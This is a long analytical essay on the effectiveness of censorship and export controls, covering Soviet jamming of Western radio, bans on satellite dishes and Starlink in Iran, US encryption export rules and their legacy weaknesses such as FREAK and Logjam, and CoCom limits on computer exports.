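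Soviet officials had understood for decades that a domestic alternative could draw listeners away from foreign radio. In 1960 the Central Committee's staff complained that Moscow's evening news reached the Siberian city of Chita at one in the morning, while VOA's came on at ten at night. Mayak, a Soviet station founded in 1964, competed with the Western stations by offering a similar mix of news and music, and its broadcasts were also used to jam them. *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* (Parta, 2007) lists the pressure on Soviet media to compete among the Western broadcasts' main effects.

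Radio Liberty is the clearest case of jamming reducing an audience. Its weekly reach rose by two-thirds within a year after jamming ended. Political excitement probably explains part of the rise, but the gains were largest in Moscow and Leningrad, where jamming had been heaviest. Between 1987 and 1989, the station's weekly reach rose from 12% to 22% among city dwellers but only from 6% to 9% in the countryside, according to *Who Were the Listeners and What Did They Hear?* (Parta, 2007).

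But most of Radio Liberty's new listeners came from other Western stations, and the total audience for Western radio increased only slightly. Under jamming, people often settled for whichever station they could hear. Two-thirds of Radio Liberty's weekly listeners in 1986 also heard another Western station that week, but by 1989 fewer than half did. There was a large unmet demand for Radio Liberty, but not for Western radio as a whole, because most people who wanted Western radio were already hearing some.

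Weekly reach also doesn't measure how often people listened. About 8% of adults heard a Western station on an average day in 1980 and about 12% in 1989, while weekly reach was about 25% in both years. Multiplying daily reach by seven and dividing by weekly reach shows that the average listener tuned in 2.2 days a week in 1980 and 3.4 in 1989. Parta contrasts the higher figure with listening "under jamming", but the 1980 figures come from a time when only Radio Liberty was jammed, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of jamming on VOA or the BBC. It does show that total listening can grow by half without any change in weekly reach.

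The authorities screened travellers for loyalty, which probably lowered the estimates for Radio Liberty most, since it was the most politically awkward station to admit to. Separate interviews with about 25,000 emigrants gave a consistent picture of how people listened. Once pollsters could work inside the country, their surveys suggested that 30–40% of adults had heard Western radio during the Cold War. Parta (2007) treats this as confirmation, but it is a fairly loose check, because the share of people who have ever listened must be at least as high as the share who listened in any one year. The yearly figures could therefore have been somewhat too high without contradicting the later surveys. The surveys do rule out the possibility that the stations invented the large audience.

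Jamming probably deterred people with only a mild interest the most. In a study from the early 1980s, Parta's team classed one in eight urban adults as "liberals" on civil liberties, and these people made up half of Radio Liberty's audience. Only committed listeners would put up with the noise, and most of them already disliked the censors. After jamming stopped, the station's new listeners included more women and more people under 30, and they tuned in for shorter periods.

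Jamming could make foreign programmes unpleasant enough to keep casual listeners away. This was of some use to the government, but the news still reached those people. The liberals who listened most to Western radio also relied most on word of mouth, so they probably passed on much of what they heard, and jamming could not prevent that.

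## Did bans on satellite dishes work?

A satellite television receiver is much easier to spot than a shortwave radio. The satellite is about 36,000 km above the equator, and its signal is so weak on arrival that a home needs a dish, usually 60 to 90 cm across. The dish must have a clear view of the satellite, which stays at one point in the sky. From Tehran, the Hot Bird satellites, which carry many Persian-language channels, are in the south-west, about 32 degrees above the horizon. A police officer who looks up at an apartment block can often see which households have a dish.

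### Iran's ban

Iran banned satellite dishes in 1994, when perhaps one home in a hundred had one. Iran International's *Iran's defunct bans, from satellite dishes to the veil* (2025) describes how police and the Basij, a volunteer militia, slid down buildings on ropes to seize dishes in the 2000s and 2010s.

Owners mostly risked a fine. The Refugee Documentation Centre of Ireland (2009) collected reports from the 2000s. In one, a lawyer said in 2007 that the normal fine was $120 to $360. A bill in 2006 proposed fines of more than £3,000. One man died in 2004 after receiving 80 lashes on charges that included owning a dish. But the US State Department reported in the same period that most dishes in private homes kept working.

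In July 2016 the Basij destroyed 100,000 dishes in Tehran. Its commander said that more than a million Iranians had also given theirs up voluntarily, which nobody outside the government could check. By then the maximum fine was $2,800, while a smuggled dish cost under $200, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did Iran destroy 100,000 satellite dishes?*

Even on the lowest estimate of ownership, 100,000 dishes was less than 2% of the country's total. If the Basij seized that many every year, an owner could expect to lose about $4 a year in equipment, or about $50 if every seizure also brought the maximum fine. According to Trend, people usually put up a new dish within days.

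Iran also jammed the broadcasts. One of its two methods was to aim a stronger signal at the satellite, which receives channels from the ground and relays them to viewers. This spoils the picture for everyone the satellite serves, in Europe as well as Iran, so one transmitter can black out a channel nationwide, which shortwave jammers never managed. But the satellite's operator can trace the source. The French operator Eutelsat traced interference with its satellites to Tehran, and in 2010 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, called on Iran to stop. Iran's own foreign channels used the same satellites, and Eutelsat dropped them in 2012.

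The other method was to put jammers on towers and tall buildings near viewers. An 80 cm dish mainly picks up signals from a patch of sky about two degrees wide, so noise from the side must be very strong to drown out the signal. Some viewers avoided the noise by moving the dish lower. The head of Iran's weather service said the noise had also degraded the radar around Tehran, and linked it to the failure to forecast a storm that killed five people in June 2014.

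Parliament's research centre concluded, apparently that August, that the ban had not been effective. According to Radio Zamaneh's summary, the centre's explanation was that people who had once wanted only entertainment from satellite channels now turned to them for news. The centre thought the only effective response was domestic programming that met the same demand.

Enforcement then eased for a while. *Watching satellite TV in Tehran*, an opinion piece published in The New Arab in about 2015, reported that jamming had stopped for months and declared that the state had failed to stop people using dishes. That was premature, given what the Basij did in 2016. But in October 2025 Ezzatollah Zarghami, a former head of the state broadcaster, wrote in the government's newspaper that the law was "obsolete and is no longer enforced".

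### How many Iranians had a dish?

Published estimates range from under a quarter of households to over 70%. Three come from surveys. Al Bawaba's *Iran* (2000) reported one without naming the pollster. Gallup conducted another by telephone for BBG (2012), the American agency that ran VOA. Kurdpa's *Data show television, internet usage in Iran at all-time highs* (2012) gives the result. The third is the Statistical Centre of Iran's *ICT 1394*, named after the Iranian year that ended in March 2016.

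Officials and the press give other figures, usually without explaining how they got them. Iran Times cites one from the state broadcaster, and Forrester (2014), in *Iran DTH TV heading for 100%*, cites one from the newspaper *Sharq*. GAMAAN's *Use of Satellite TV channels as a news source* reports a later online poll.

| Date | Origin | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Unnamed pollster | People with a satellite connection | 29% |
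| 2012 | Gallup | Households with a dish | 26% |
| 2013 | State broadcaster | People who watch at least three hours a week | 42% |
| Probably December 2013 | Culture minister | People in Tehran who watch | Over 70% |
| January 2014 | *Sharq* | Homes with a dish | 71% |
| Early 2016 | Statistical Centre of Iran | Households with a dish | 23.5% |
| 2021 | GAMAAN | People who get news from satellite TV at least weekly | 55% |

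Some of the high figures seem to have begun as estimates for Tehran. In autumn 2013, *Pieces Of The Real Iran* (Ramsey 2013) gave 50–70% as the share of households in Tehran, while *Iran still bans satellite dishes* (Forrester 2013) gave the same range for all Iranian households. Similarly, Trend applies the culture minister's 70% to Tehran, but by 2016 The Christian Science Monitor was applying it to the whole country. *Sharq*'s 71% may be the same number.

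The low figure, often quoted as 5.7 million of 24.3 million households, is an estimate from a sample survey. In January and February 2016, government interviewers visited 24,659 households and found dishes in 25.2% of urban homes and 18.6% of rural ones, which scales up to 5,700,880 households nationally. Because the sample was so large, the sampling error is only about one percentage point.

The survey may undercount dishes because a government employee was asking people at home whether they were breaking the law. Under 1% of households have no recorded answer on multichannel television, so anyone who wanted to hide a dish presumably said no rather than refusing.

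A mix-up between Tehran and Iran can't explain the whole gap. Tehran province had 4.2 million households. If 70% of them had a dish, the survey's urban total could be right only if about 12% of homes in all other cities had one, well below the share in villages. That is hard to believe, so either the minister's figure was too high or many city dwellers denied having a dish, and probably both.

The three surveys with a direct question about dish ownership also show it falling from 29% in 2000 to 23.5% in 2016, while all other accounts describe a boom. The surveys may mainly have measured how many people would admit to owning a dish.

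The people who quoted other numbers had motives too. *why iran regime is afraid of satellite* (farmhand22, 2016), a post on an opposition blog, quotes Tehran's prosecutor complaining that officials cited 60% to undercut the police. Foreign channels were taking the state broadcaster's audience, which gave it a reason to prefer a low figure, so its 42% is probably closer to a minimum. GAMAAN's poll reached over 20,000 people, but the sample was so unrepresentative that, after weighting, it was about as informative as a random sample of 1,043. A reasonable guess is that 40% to 55% of Iranians had satellite television at home in the mid-2010s.

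The ban failed to keep dishes rare, but it may have kept some homes from getting one. In nearby Arab countries, where nobody confiscated dishes, almost every home ended up with one.

### Why some bans held

China banned most private dishes in October 1993, and foreign channels never became a mass medium there, although many people bought illegal dishes. A month before the ban, Rupert Murdoch, who had just bought control of the Asian satellite broadcaster Star TV, had called satellite television a threat to totalitarian regimes everywhere. The rules required permits for dishes and let some hotels and institutions receive foreign channels. Cable companies wired the cities and sold dozens of domestic channels cheaply, and the state later gave many villages dishes that received only a Chinese satellite. Star dropped the BBC from its service to China in 1994, so pressure on the broadcaster also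 helped limit foreign channels.

Singapore also barred private dishes. More than four in five residents lived in public housing, which made it easy to forbid dishes on the outside of buildings. From 1995, a licensed cable company offered foreign channels. Malaysia banned dishes until 1996, when it allowed small ones for Astro, a licensed service whose decoders showed only approved channels. Within about twenty years, most Malaysian homes subscribed to Astro.

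Saudi Arabia banned satellite dishes in 1994 but barely enforced the ban. Businessmen close to the royal family owned some of the biggest Arabic satellite networks, so much of what Saudis watched illegally was acceptable to their rulers.

In Iraq under Saddam Hussein, people could go to prison for owning a dish, and few in government-held areas risked it. In the Kurdish north, outside Baghdad's control, people owned dishes openly. Within weeks of the government's fall in April 2003, traders were selling dishes on the streets of Baghdad. By that autumn, an American government poll in several cities found that roughly a third of homes had satellite television.

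Four factors could account for these differences: how visible the dish is, what it costs, whether people have a permitted alternative, and whether the police will enter homes.

Visibility by itself explains little about why some bans worked better than others, because dishes were about equally visible everywhere. It helps enforcement only when a government is ready to act on what it sees. Price doesn't explain the differences well either. Iraqis in 2003 were poorer than Iranians and bought dishes as soon as they safely could. Price probably mattered more in the early 1990s, when equipment was expensive, and in China, where cable was cheaper than a dish.

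Iraq's ban worked because the government was willing to punish dish owners, which suppressed a large demand for satellite television until the government fell. Iranian police also entered homes, but they usually took the dish without arresting its owner. In the 2000 survey, only 6% of respondents gave fear of punishment as their reason for not having satellite television.

The best explanation for why some bans lasted without much force is that viewers had a legal alternative. The alternative had to offer what people wanted to watch, not just more channels. Iran's state broadcaster ran eight national and 30 provincial channels, and 67% of homes had digital terrestrial television in early 2016, yet viewers still wanted Turkish soap operas and uncensored news. Filterwatch (2021) examined a later Iranian alternative, state-regulated internet television, but under 6% of homes had internet television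 in 2016.

China may also have had an easier task. More than 120 Persian-language channels were broadcasting to Iran by about 2015, many of them run by exiles, while few foreign stations made comparable programmes for mainland China. With only six countries to compare, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of cable from the effect of having less to watch on a dish.

### Starlink in Iran

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, uses thousands of satellites a few hundred kilometres above the Earth. Its terminals are about the size of a large laptop and can send data as well as receive it, so people can use them to send video out of the country. The terminals keep working when the state cuts the domestic internet.

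Iran has never allowed legal imports of Starlink terminals (Naharnet, *Iran calls seized Starlink devices 'spoils of war'*, 2026). A 2025 law set prison terms of six months to two years for personal use and longer terms for dealers. Smugglers bring terminals in anyway, sometimes with help from foreign governments. A former Israeli prime minister admitted that Israel had sent some to help protesters (Cornwell and Scheer, *Israel smuggled Starlink systems into Iran, former PM says*, 2026).

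Activists estimated that Iran had around 50,000 Starlink terminals in January 2026, though SpaceX has not published the actual number. If ten people shared each terminal, half a million people would have access, which is well under 1% of the population. Satellite television reaches perhaps half. But a few Starlink users can matter a great deal during an internet shutdown, because Persian-language satellite channels can broadcast the videos they send abroad to everyone in Iran with a dish.

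TRT Haber's *İran polisi* reports a police statement from August 2026 that officers had seized 997 terminals and detained 163 people in four months. At that rate, police would seize about 6% of 50,000 terminals a year. They seized about six terminals for every person they detained, so they were probably catching mostly dealers. In November, Press TV's *Iran dismantles terrorist cells in Kordestan, seizes 70 Starlink devices* (2026) reported another seizure.

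Interference has probably reduced use more than seizures have. Iran shut down the internet on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, and Starlink users soon reported serious disruption. Researchers who follow Iran's internet said roughly 30% of data packets were getting lost, and over 80% in some places. One likely method was jamming GPS, which terminals use to locate themselves and the satellites. InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026) reports that the head of Iran's National Centre for Cyberspace claimed the operation was completely successful. That is an exaggeration, since activists were still getting online through Starlink.

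A satellite TV dish only receives, so nobody can detect it by its signal. A satellite internet terminal also transmits, so police can search for its signal, but the narrow beam points at the sky and is hard to pick up from the street. The terminal's Wi-Fi network may be easier to find.

The bigger difference is that a terminal needs an account. Anyone who buys a dish can watch unencrypted channels without the broadcaster's knowledge, but SpaceX knows roughly where each terminal is and can switch it off. This gives SpaceX very effective control over access, but Iran can't command SpaceX. Iran complained to the ITU, whose radio board sided with it and pressed the United States and Norway, the countries responsible for Starlink's frequency filings, to have the service stopped in Iran. SpaceX kept it running, and activists said in January 2026 that it had waived the fee for Iranian users. The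 dispute continued that October, when Iran summoned Norway's ambassador, according to *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026), published by an Iranian opposition group.

SpaceX may not be able to control who uses its terminals either. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Iranian forces had used Starlink in attacks on American forces. SpaceX called this "patently false", but the newspaper stood by its report (Ya Libnan, *Iran calls seized Starlink gear 'lawful spoils'*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the report, and said that whoever seized the equipment could decide how to use it.

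If Iran used Starlink against US forces, as reported, the ability to switch terminals off was not enough to prevent it, probably because a soldier's terminal can look much like a protester's from a distance. Cutting off the whole country would disconnect soldiers and protesters alike. *Iran Reportedly Used Starlink Against US Forces* (Pritchard, 2026) lists new identity checks, limits on resellers and a 100 mph speed cap. Identity checks do little about a terminal that police took from someone who had already passed them, but the speed cap should still make it useless on a fast drone.

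## Did export rules slow the spread of strong encryption?

From the early Cold War until 2000, the United States limited exports of encryption products so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreigners' messages. Governments that jammed radio stations and seized satellite dishes, by contrast, wanted to control what their own people heard and watched.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and a cipher is the method for combining it with the message. Most modern commercial ciphers are public, so secrecy depends on the key. Until the 1970s, the sender and recipient had to agree on a secret key in advance. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a person's published key but only that person's private key can decrypt it.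 This lets strangers communicate securely, such as a customer sending a card number to an online shop.

### What key length means

An n-bit key is a string of n digits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^n possible keys. If the cipher has no flaw, an attacker has to try them one after another, and each extra bit doubles the work.

In January 1996 an MIT student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. According to the National Research Council, the computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so testing all of them would have taken about 15 days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, so the same computer would have needed about 2,750 years.

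That makes 56-bit keys look safer than they were, because general-purpose computers are poorly suited to breaking them. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine it had built from custom chips for under $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and was about 36,000 times as fast per dollar as the student's computer.

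| Key length | Possible keys | All keys on the 1996 computer | All keys on the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^20 years |

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. That seems much too fast. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to search slightly more than half of the 40-bit keys in eight days. Each workstation averaged under 7,000 keys a second, so one alone would have needed about five years to try every key.

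Even weak encryption hinders an intelligence agency that scans huge volumes of traffic, because the agency has to decide within a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. The 1998 key-cracking machine took six seconds to find an average 40-bit key, so it could have opened only about 14,000 messages a day. Weak encryption on a few per cent of the world's traffic would therefore have been a serious obstacle to scanning, though it would not have protected anyone the agency had already singled out.

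### How the licences worked

Until 1996, US law treated most encryption as a munition. Exporters needed approval from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The department had no deadline, and courts could not review its decisions. It could also ignore whether buyers could get an equivalent product from a supplier outside US control (foreign availability). Exporters usually had to name the final customer, which was hard for companies that sold through shops.

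The department made exceptions for banks, which could buy strong encryption for money transactions, and for foreign subsidiaries of American companies, which could usually get a licence. But it also controlled products that had no encryption if they had an interface that let customers add it.

In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to put mass-market programs under the Commerce Department's much easier rules if they used one of two approved ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. Public keys used to exchange those keys could have at most 512 bits. (Public keys have to be longer because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every value.) The National Research Council's committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and concluded that the number was most likely a political compromise.

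The rules then loosened in stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* sets out.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over all commercial encryption. Companies may export 56-bit products if they promise to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. |
| 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products without that promise, after one review. |
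| January 2000 | Companies may export retail products with keys of any length, after one review, to all but seven countries. |

Moving encryption export controls to the Commerce Department in 1996 changed less than it seemed to. Officials kept many of the old conditions, and the law that made Commerce consider foreign availability for other goods still did not apply to encryption. The government also kept some restrictions in 2000, when it did not count products that protect a telephone company's network as retail. National communication systems were the NSA's main target.

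The export rules weakened the encryption that many Americans used, even though no law limited its use within the country. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product was expensive, so many sold only a version weak enough to export. In early 1996 the boxed version of Netscape Navigator, a popular web browser, supported 128-bit keys, but the version that anyone could download was limited to weak keys, and far more Americans used the download.

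### The 1996 assessment

A National Research Council committee of 16 experts, 13 of whom had security clearances, made the most careful attempt to judge the policy. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to more and more messages in the long run, but they wanted to delay this loss.

The committee concluded that the controls had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and the rules limited what they could sell abroad. Foreign companies had not filled the gap. Many sold separate encryption programs, but very few built encryption into the word processors, browsers and operating systems that people already used. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign program with encryption built in.

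Integration mattered because most people will not install a separate program and run it on every file. Companies were also reluctant to rely on free software from the internet that no reputable firm supported. Lack of skill was not the main obstacle. The committee thought hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download such software.

It also qualified this finding. Low demand probably explained part of the low use abroad, major powers had their own ciphers, and some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. Companies also had legal ways around the rules. A company could sell a foreign partner a product without encryption, along with its source code (the text that programmers write), and the partner could add encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, the American company that owned the two approved ciphers, announced a partnership with Chinese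 government scientists to develop new encryption software.

### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls often cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, as evidence of foreign competition. The survey had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but that total included American products. By December 1997 it had grown to 1,619, of which 656 were foreign.

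Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the count in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), based on work at George Washington University. They searched the web and asked for information on mailing lists, and found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

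These counts show that foreigners could buy strong encryption, but not how many did. A program with ten customers adds as much to the total as one with ten million. Many entries were also based on brochures. The National Research Council noted that Trusted Information Systems had obtained fewer than 10% of the products it counted.

Some foreign products were much weaker than they looked. One British program let users choose a key of a single character and recommended at least six, drawn from letters and digits with no distinction between capitals and small letters. Six such characters give 36^6 combinations, or about 2.2 billion. The MIT student's computer could have tried them all in 44 minutes, whereas a full search of the 40-bit keys that American companies could export would have taken it 15 days. (The committee had no reason to think that American programs of the same kind were better.)

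Hoffman and colleagues judged the average foreign product to be as good as an American one by 1999. They also relayed the case of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers did and grew from almost nothing to half of the European internet banking market in about four years. Its growth suggests that where customers badly wanted strong encryption, the controls delayed it by only a few years, until a foreign supplier took the business.

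Critics argued that the controls were useless because strong encryption was available everywhere, but also that they were a powerful obstacle to privacy. These claims can both be true if they apply to different people. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) quotes the campaigner Alan Davidson, who told Congress that criminals and rogue governments already had the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people still lacked it in mass-market products.

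If that was right, the policy harmed people it was not meant to target. But intelligence agencies also listen to foreign officials and companies who are neither criminals nor cryptographers and who use ordinary software. Low use of encryption among ordinary people may also have made careful targets easier to find, because an encrypted message stands out when hardly anyone encrypts, and the agency knows to record it.

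### PGP and the printed book

Anyone with a computer could copy encryption software, and much of it came from individuals who had no export business to lose. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Other people posted it on American internet sites, and it soon spread around the world.

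US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993, according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Prosecutors ended it in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not try to stop the book. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the program.

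The US government required a licence to export encryption code on disk but not on paper. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book. The State Department said the book needed no licence but the disk did. Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case in 1996, holding that the rule was aimed at what the code could do and not at the ideas in it.

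### What the courts held

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and sued the State Department in 1995. In April 1996 a federal district judge, Marilyn Patel, held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules. That order protected only Bernstein, and the court suspended it during the government's appeal.

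In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision two to one. The majority held that source code, as cryptographers use it, expresses ideas. It then found that the licensing system lacked the safeguards required for a prior restraint on speech. Officials had no firm deadline, applicants could not take a refusal to court, and the government did not have to prove its case to a judge. The dissenting judge thought most people used encryption code to protect messages, not to express anything, and that exporting it was therefore closer to conduct than to speech.

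In September 1999, two weeks after the White House announced that it would relax the rules, the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The court never held the new hearing, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code. The case therefore did not establish a constitutional right to publish code, although people often say it did.

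A narrower ruling did survive in *Junger v. Daley*, where the Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that a court may also consider what the code does when it runs. To restrict the code, the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test. The test could matter again for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

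### Key escrow and the end of the controls

The government also tried to let strong encryption spread while keeping a way to read it. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. Using the chip was voluntary, and few people bought it. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use its encryption without giving the government access. Officials then offered easier export rules to companies that built key recovery into their own products, but dropped that condition in 1998.

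Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute and concluded that key escrow failed because of the industry's warnings about lost growth. The interviews took place more than twenty years later, and many of the interviewees had reputations to protect. The expected losses were also very uncertain. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected that the export controls would cost $35 billion to $95 billion over five years.

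Congress probably determined when the controls ended. By 1999, a bill to lift most of them had passed five committees and had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives. The administration then changed the rules itself, which let it keep the power to tighten them again. Diffie and Landau also say that free software had made the controls harder to enforce, because programmers around the world could add encryption to it.

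The Clinton administration had tried to get its allies to restrict encryption exports too. In 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, to cover mass-market encryption with keys over 64 bits. But each member decided how to apply the controls, and in June 2000 the European Union let encryption be exported freely among its members and to its close partners. The United States matched that policy within weeks.

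### What secure websites show

Secure websites are the best evidence of how much the rules slowed the use of strong encryption. Anyone can connect to a site and see which ciphers it accepts, so researchers do not have to rely on self-reports.

The British company Netcraft began surveying these sites while the controls were still in force. *Netcraft Survey Analyzes Use of Encrypted Transactions* reported that about one in three sites run by non-US companies could use 128-bit encryption, which means that about two in three could not. Netcraft still took the figure as a sign that the rules had done little to inconvenience foreign businesses. In January 2000, the month the controls ended, over 40% of sites outside the United States still offered only weak ciphers, according to Netcraft's *Most sites ready for SSL progress*. A later survey put the share at about 0.2% of all sites.

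Eric Murray, an American security consultant, tested 8,081 secure servers in 2000 and rated 31.5% of them weak (Livingston 2000, *Beware of Web servers' weak security standards*). Some of these had faults unrelated to export rules, such as expired certificates. *Changes In Deployment Of Cryptography, And Possible Causes* (2001), the summary of a talk by Murray, reports that about 25% of the servers tested in 2000 had only export-grade encryption. The slides *So, what is used?* show that the share of weak servers had fallen to 23% by 2001. The improvement came soon after the export rules changed, but faster hardware and newer software arrived at the same time.

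Comparing countries helps to separate the effect of the rules from ordinary neglect. In early 2002 Netcraft measured the length of sites' public keys, a different test from the one it used in 2000. *Crypto regulations cast long shadow* reports that 15.1% of sites in the United States had short keys, compared with 26.5% in Britain and 41.1% in France, which had also restricted encryption at home until shortly before.

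The American figure is a rough estimate of how many sites used short keys through neglect, because the export rules had never stopped American sites from using long ones. The worldwide share was about 18%. eWeek's *SSL Keys Coming Up Short* reports that about 84,000 of the 137,000 servers in the sample were American, so the share outside the United States must have been about 23%, roughly 8 points above the American figure. Two years after the export controls ended, they could therefore explain short keys at about 8% of foreign sites at most, and local laws such as France's accounted for some of those.

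These surveys probably understate how long the rules affected ordinary users. A browser and a website have to support the same cipher, so a French customer with an exported American browser usually got a 40-bit connection even if the shop's server supported stronger encryption. Browsers also showed the same padlock symbol for weak and strong encryption, as Netcraft pointed out, so most customers had no way to know that they should complain.

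### How long was the delay?

The delay depended on who wanted the encryption. The following estimates are rough.

| Who | Likely delay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Major powers | None | They designed their own ciphers. |
| Skilled and motivated individuals | Almost none after 1991 | They could download PGP. |
| Foreign banks | A year or two | They had exemptions, and companies such as Brokat filled gaps. |
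| Ordinary businesses and web users abroad | Two to four years | They relied on American mass-market software. |

Judging by Netscape's browser, export rules delayed strong encryption for ordinary foreign users by about four years. Americans could buy a version with 128-bit keys by early 1996 at the latest, but most foreigners could not legally get an equivalent American product until January 2000. The average delay was probably shorter, since a third or more of foreign sites had found strong server software before the controls ended, and many businesses had no use for it in 1996.

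Diffie and Landau give the policy more credit and write that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. This claim is hard to test. For most of those years, few civilians had computers that exchanged messages, so hardly anyone wanted encryption and it might have spread slowly even without the rules.

The end of the controls revealed little unmet demand for encryption outside online shopping. After January 2000, encryption spread quickly among sites that already handled card numbers, but most other web traffic stayed unencrypted for many years. Firefox users did not load more than half of their pages over an encrypted connection until early 2017. For everyday browsing, cost and indifference seem to have mattered far more than export law. The controls may still have contributed, because the web developed while they were in force, and adding security to an existing system is much harder than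 building it in from the start.

### Weak ciphers left behind

The controls also caused harm long after they ended. When a browser connects to a secure site, it sends a list of the ciphers it supports, and the site picks one. In the 1990s companies added export-grade ciphers to these lists so that American and exported software could work together, and many never removed them.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who controls part of the network, such as the Wi-Fi in a café, changes the browser's request for normal encryption into a request for the export-grade version. A site that still supports that version replies with a 512-bit public key. Browsers should reject a key they did not request, but a bug made several popular ones accept it. The attacker then factors the key, which took about seven hours on rented computers and cost about $100. Many sites used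 the same short key for long periods, so an attacker who broke it once could read many connections. Roughly a third of secure websites still supported these keys at the time.

Logjam, which researchers announced that May, used the same trick on another way of exchanging keys. The weakness was in the protocol that browsers and websites shared, so the attack didn't need a bug in the browser. Because many sites used the same prime number, an attacker could do most of the calculation in advance and then break each connection in about a minute.

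Kehl and colleagues call both weaknesses a direct result of the split between domestic and export-grade encryption. The split does explain where the weak ciphers came from, but software companies had fifteen years to remove them after the rules changed. It is unknown how often anyone used either attack on real victims.

*A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) describes a third attack, DROWN, which researchers published the same year. It exploited servers that still supported a 1995 version of the web's encryption protocol, and its general form worked by breaking 40-bit export keys.

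## Did export controls slow the spread of computers and chips?

Controls on hardware should work better than controls on software, because hardware spreads more slowly. Anyone with a copy of the encryption program PGP could make another for free. But each computer has to be made in a factory, few countries can make the best chips, and a smuggler who gets one supercomputer across a border can't copy it to make more.

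### CoCom and the Soviet lag

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It met in Paris and kept a common list of goods that members agreed to control, which in the early years included typewriters. CoCom could also stop a member's export, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. No treaty bound its 17 members, and only the United States controlled what buyers later did with its goods, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

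CoCom mostly aimed to delay the spread of computers. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology* (1988) that the allies lifted the limits on a given technology after about five years on average.

The Soviet Union was at least that far behind in most kinds of equipment. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when American and Soviet factories first delivered civilian products that did the same job.

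| Equipment | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | 9 years or more |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |

First deliveries understate the gap for most users, because a factory may deliver only a few machines at first. The CIA added about four years to the mainframe figure to account for quantity, quality and cost. Its *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 in the United States.

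The shortage mostly affected people CoCom was not trying to stop. The CIA thought that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, and that ordinary users and the Eastern European allies went without. But the military lacked the supercomputers and fast disks it needed for work such as missile defence.

### How much of the lag came from the controls?

The CIA's 1985 report listed many reasons for the lag, and export controls were not among them. Planners rewarded factories for meeting quotas, so managers neglected quality and avoided new designs. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work. Officials also worried that computers, like photocopiers, would loosen their control of information. Factories offered so little service that customers repaired their own machines, often changing the circuits to the point where standard programs no longer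 ran.

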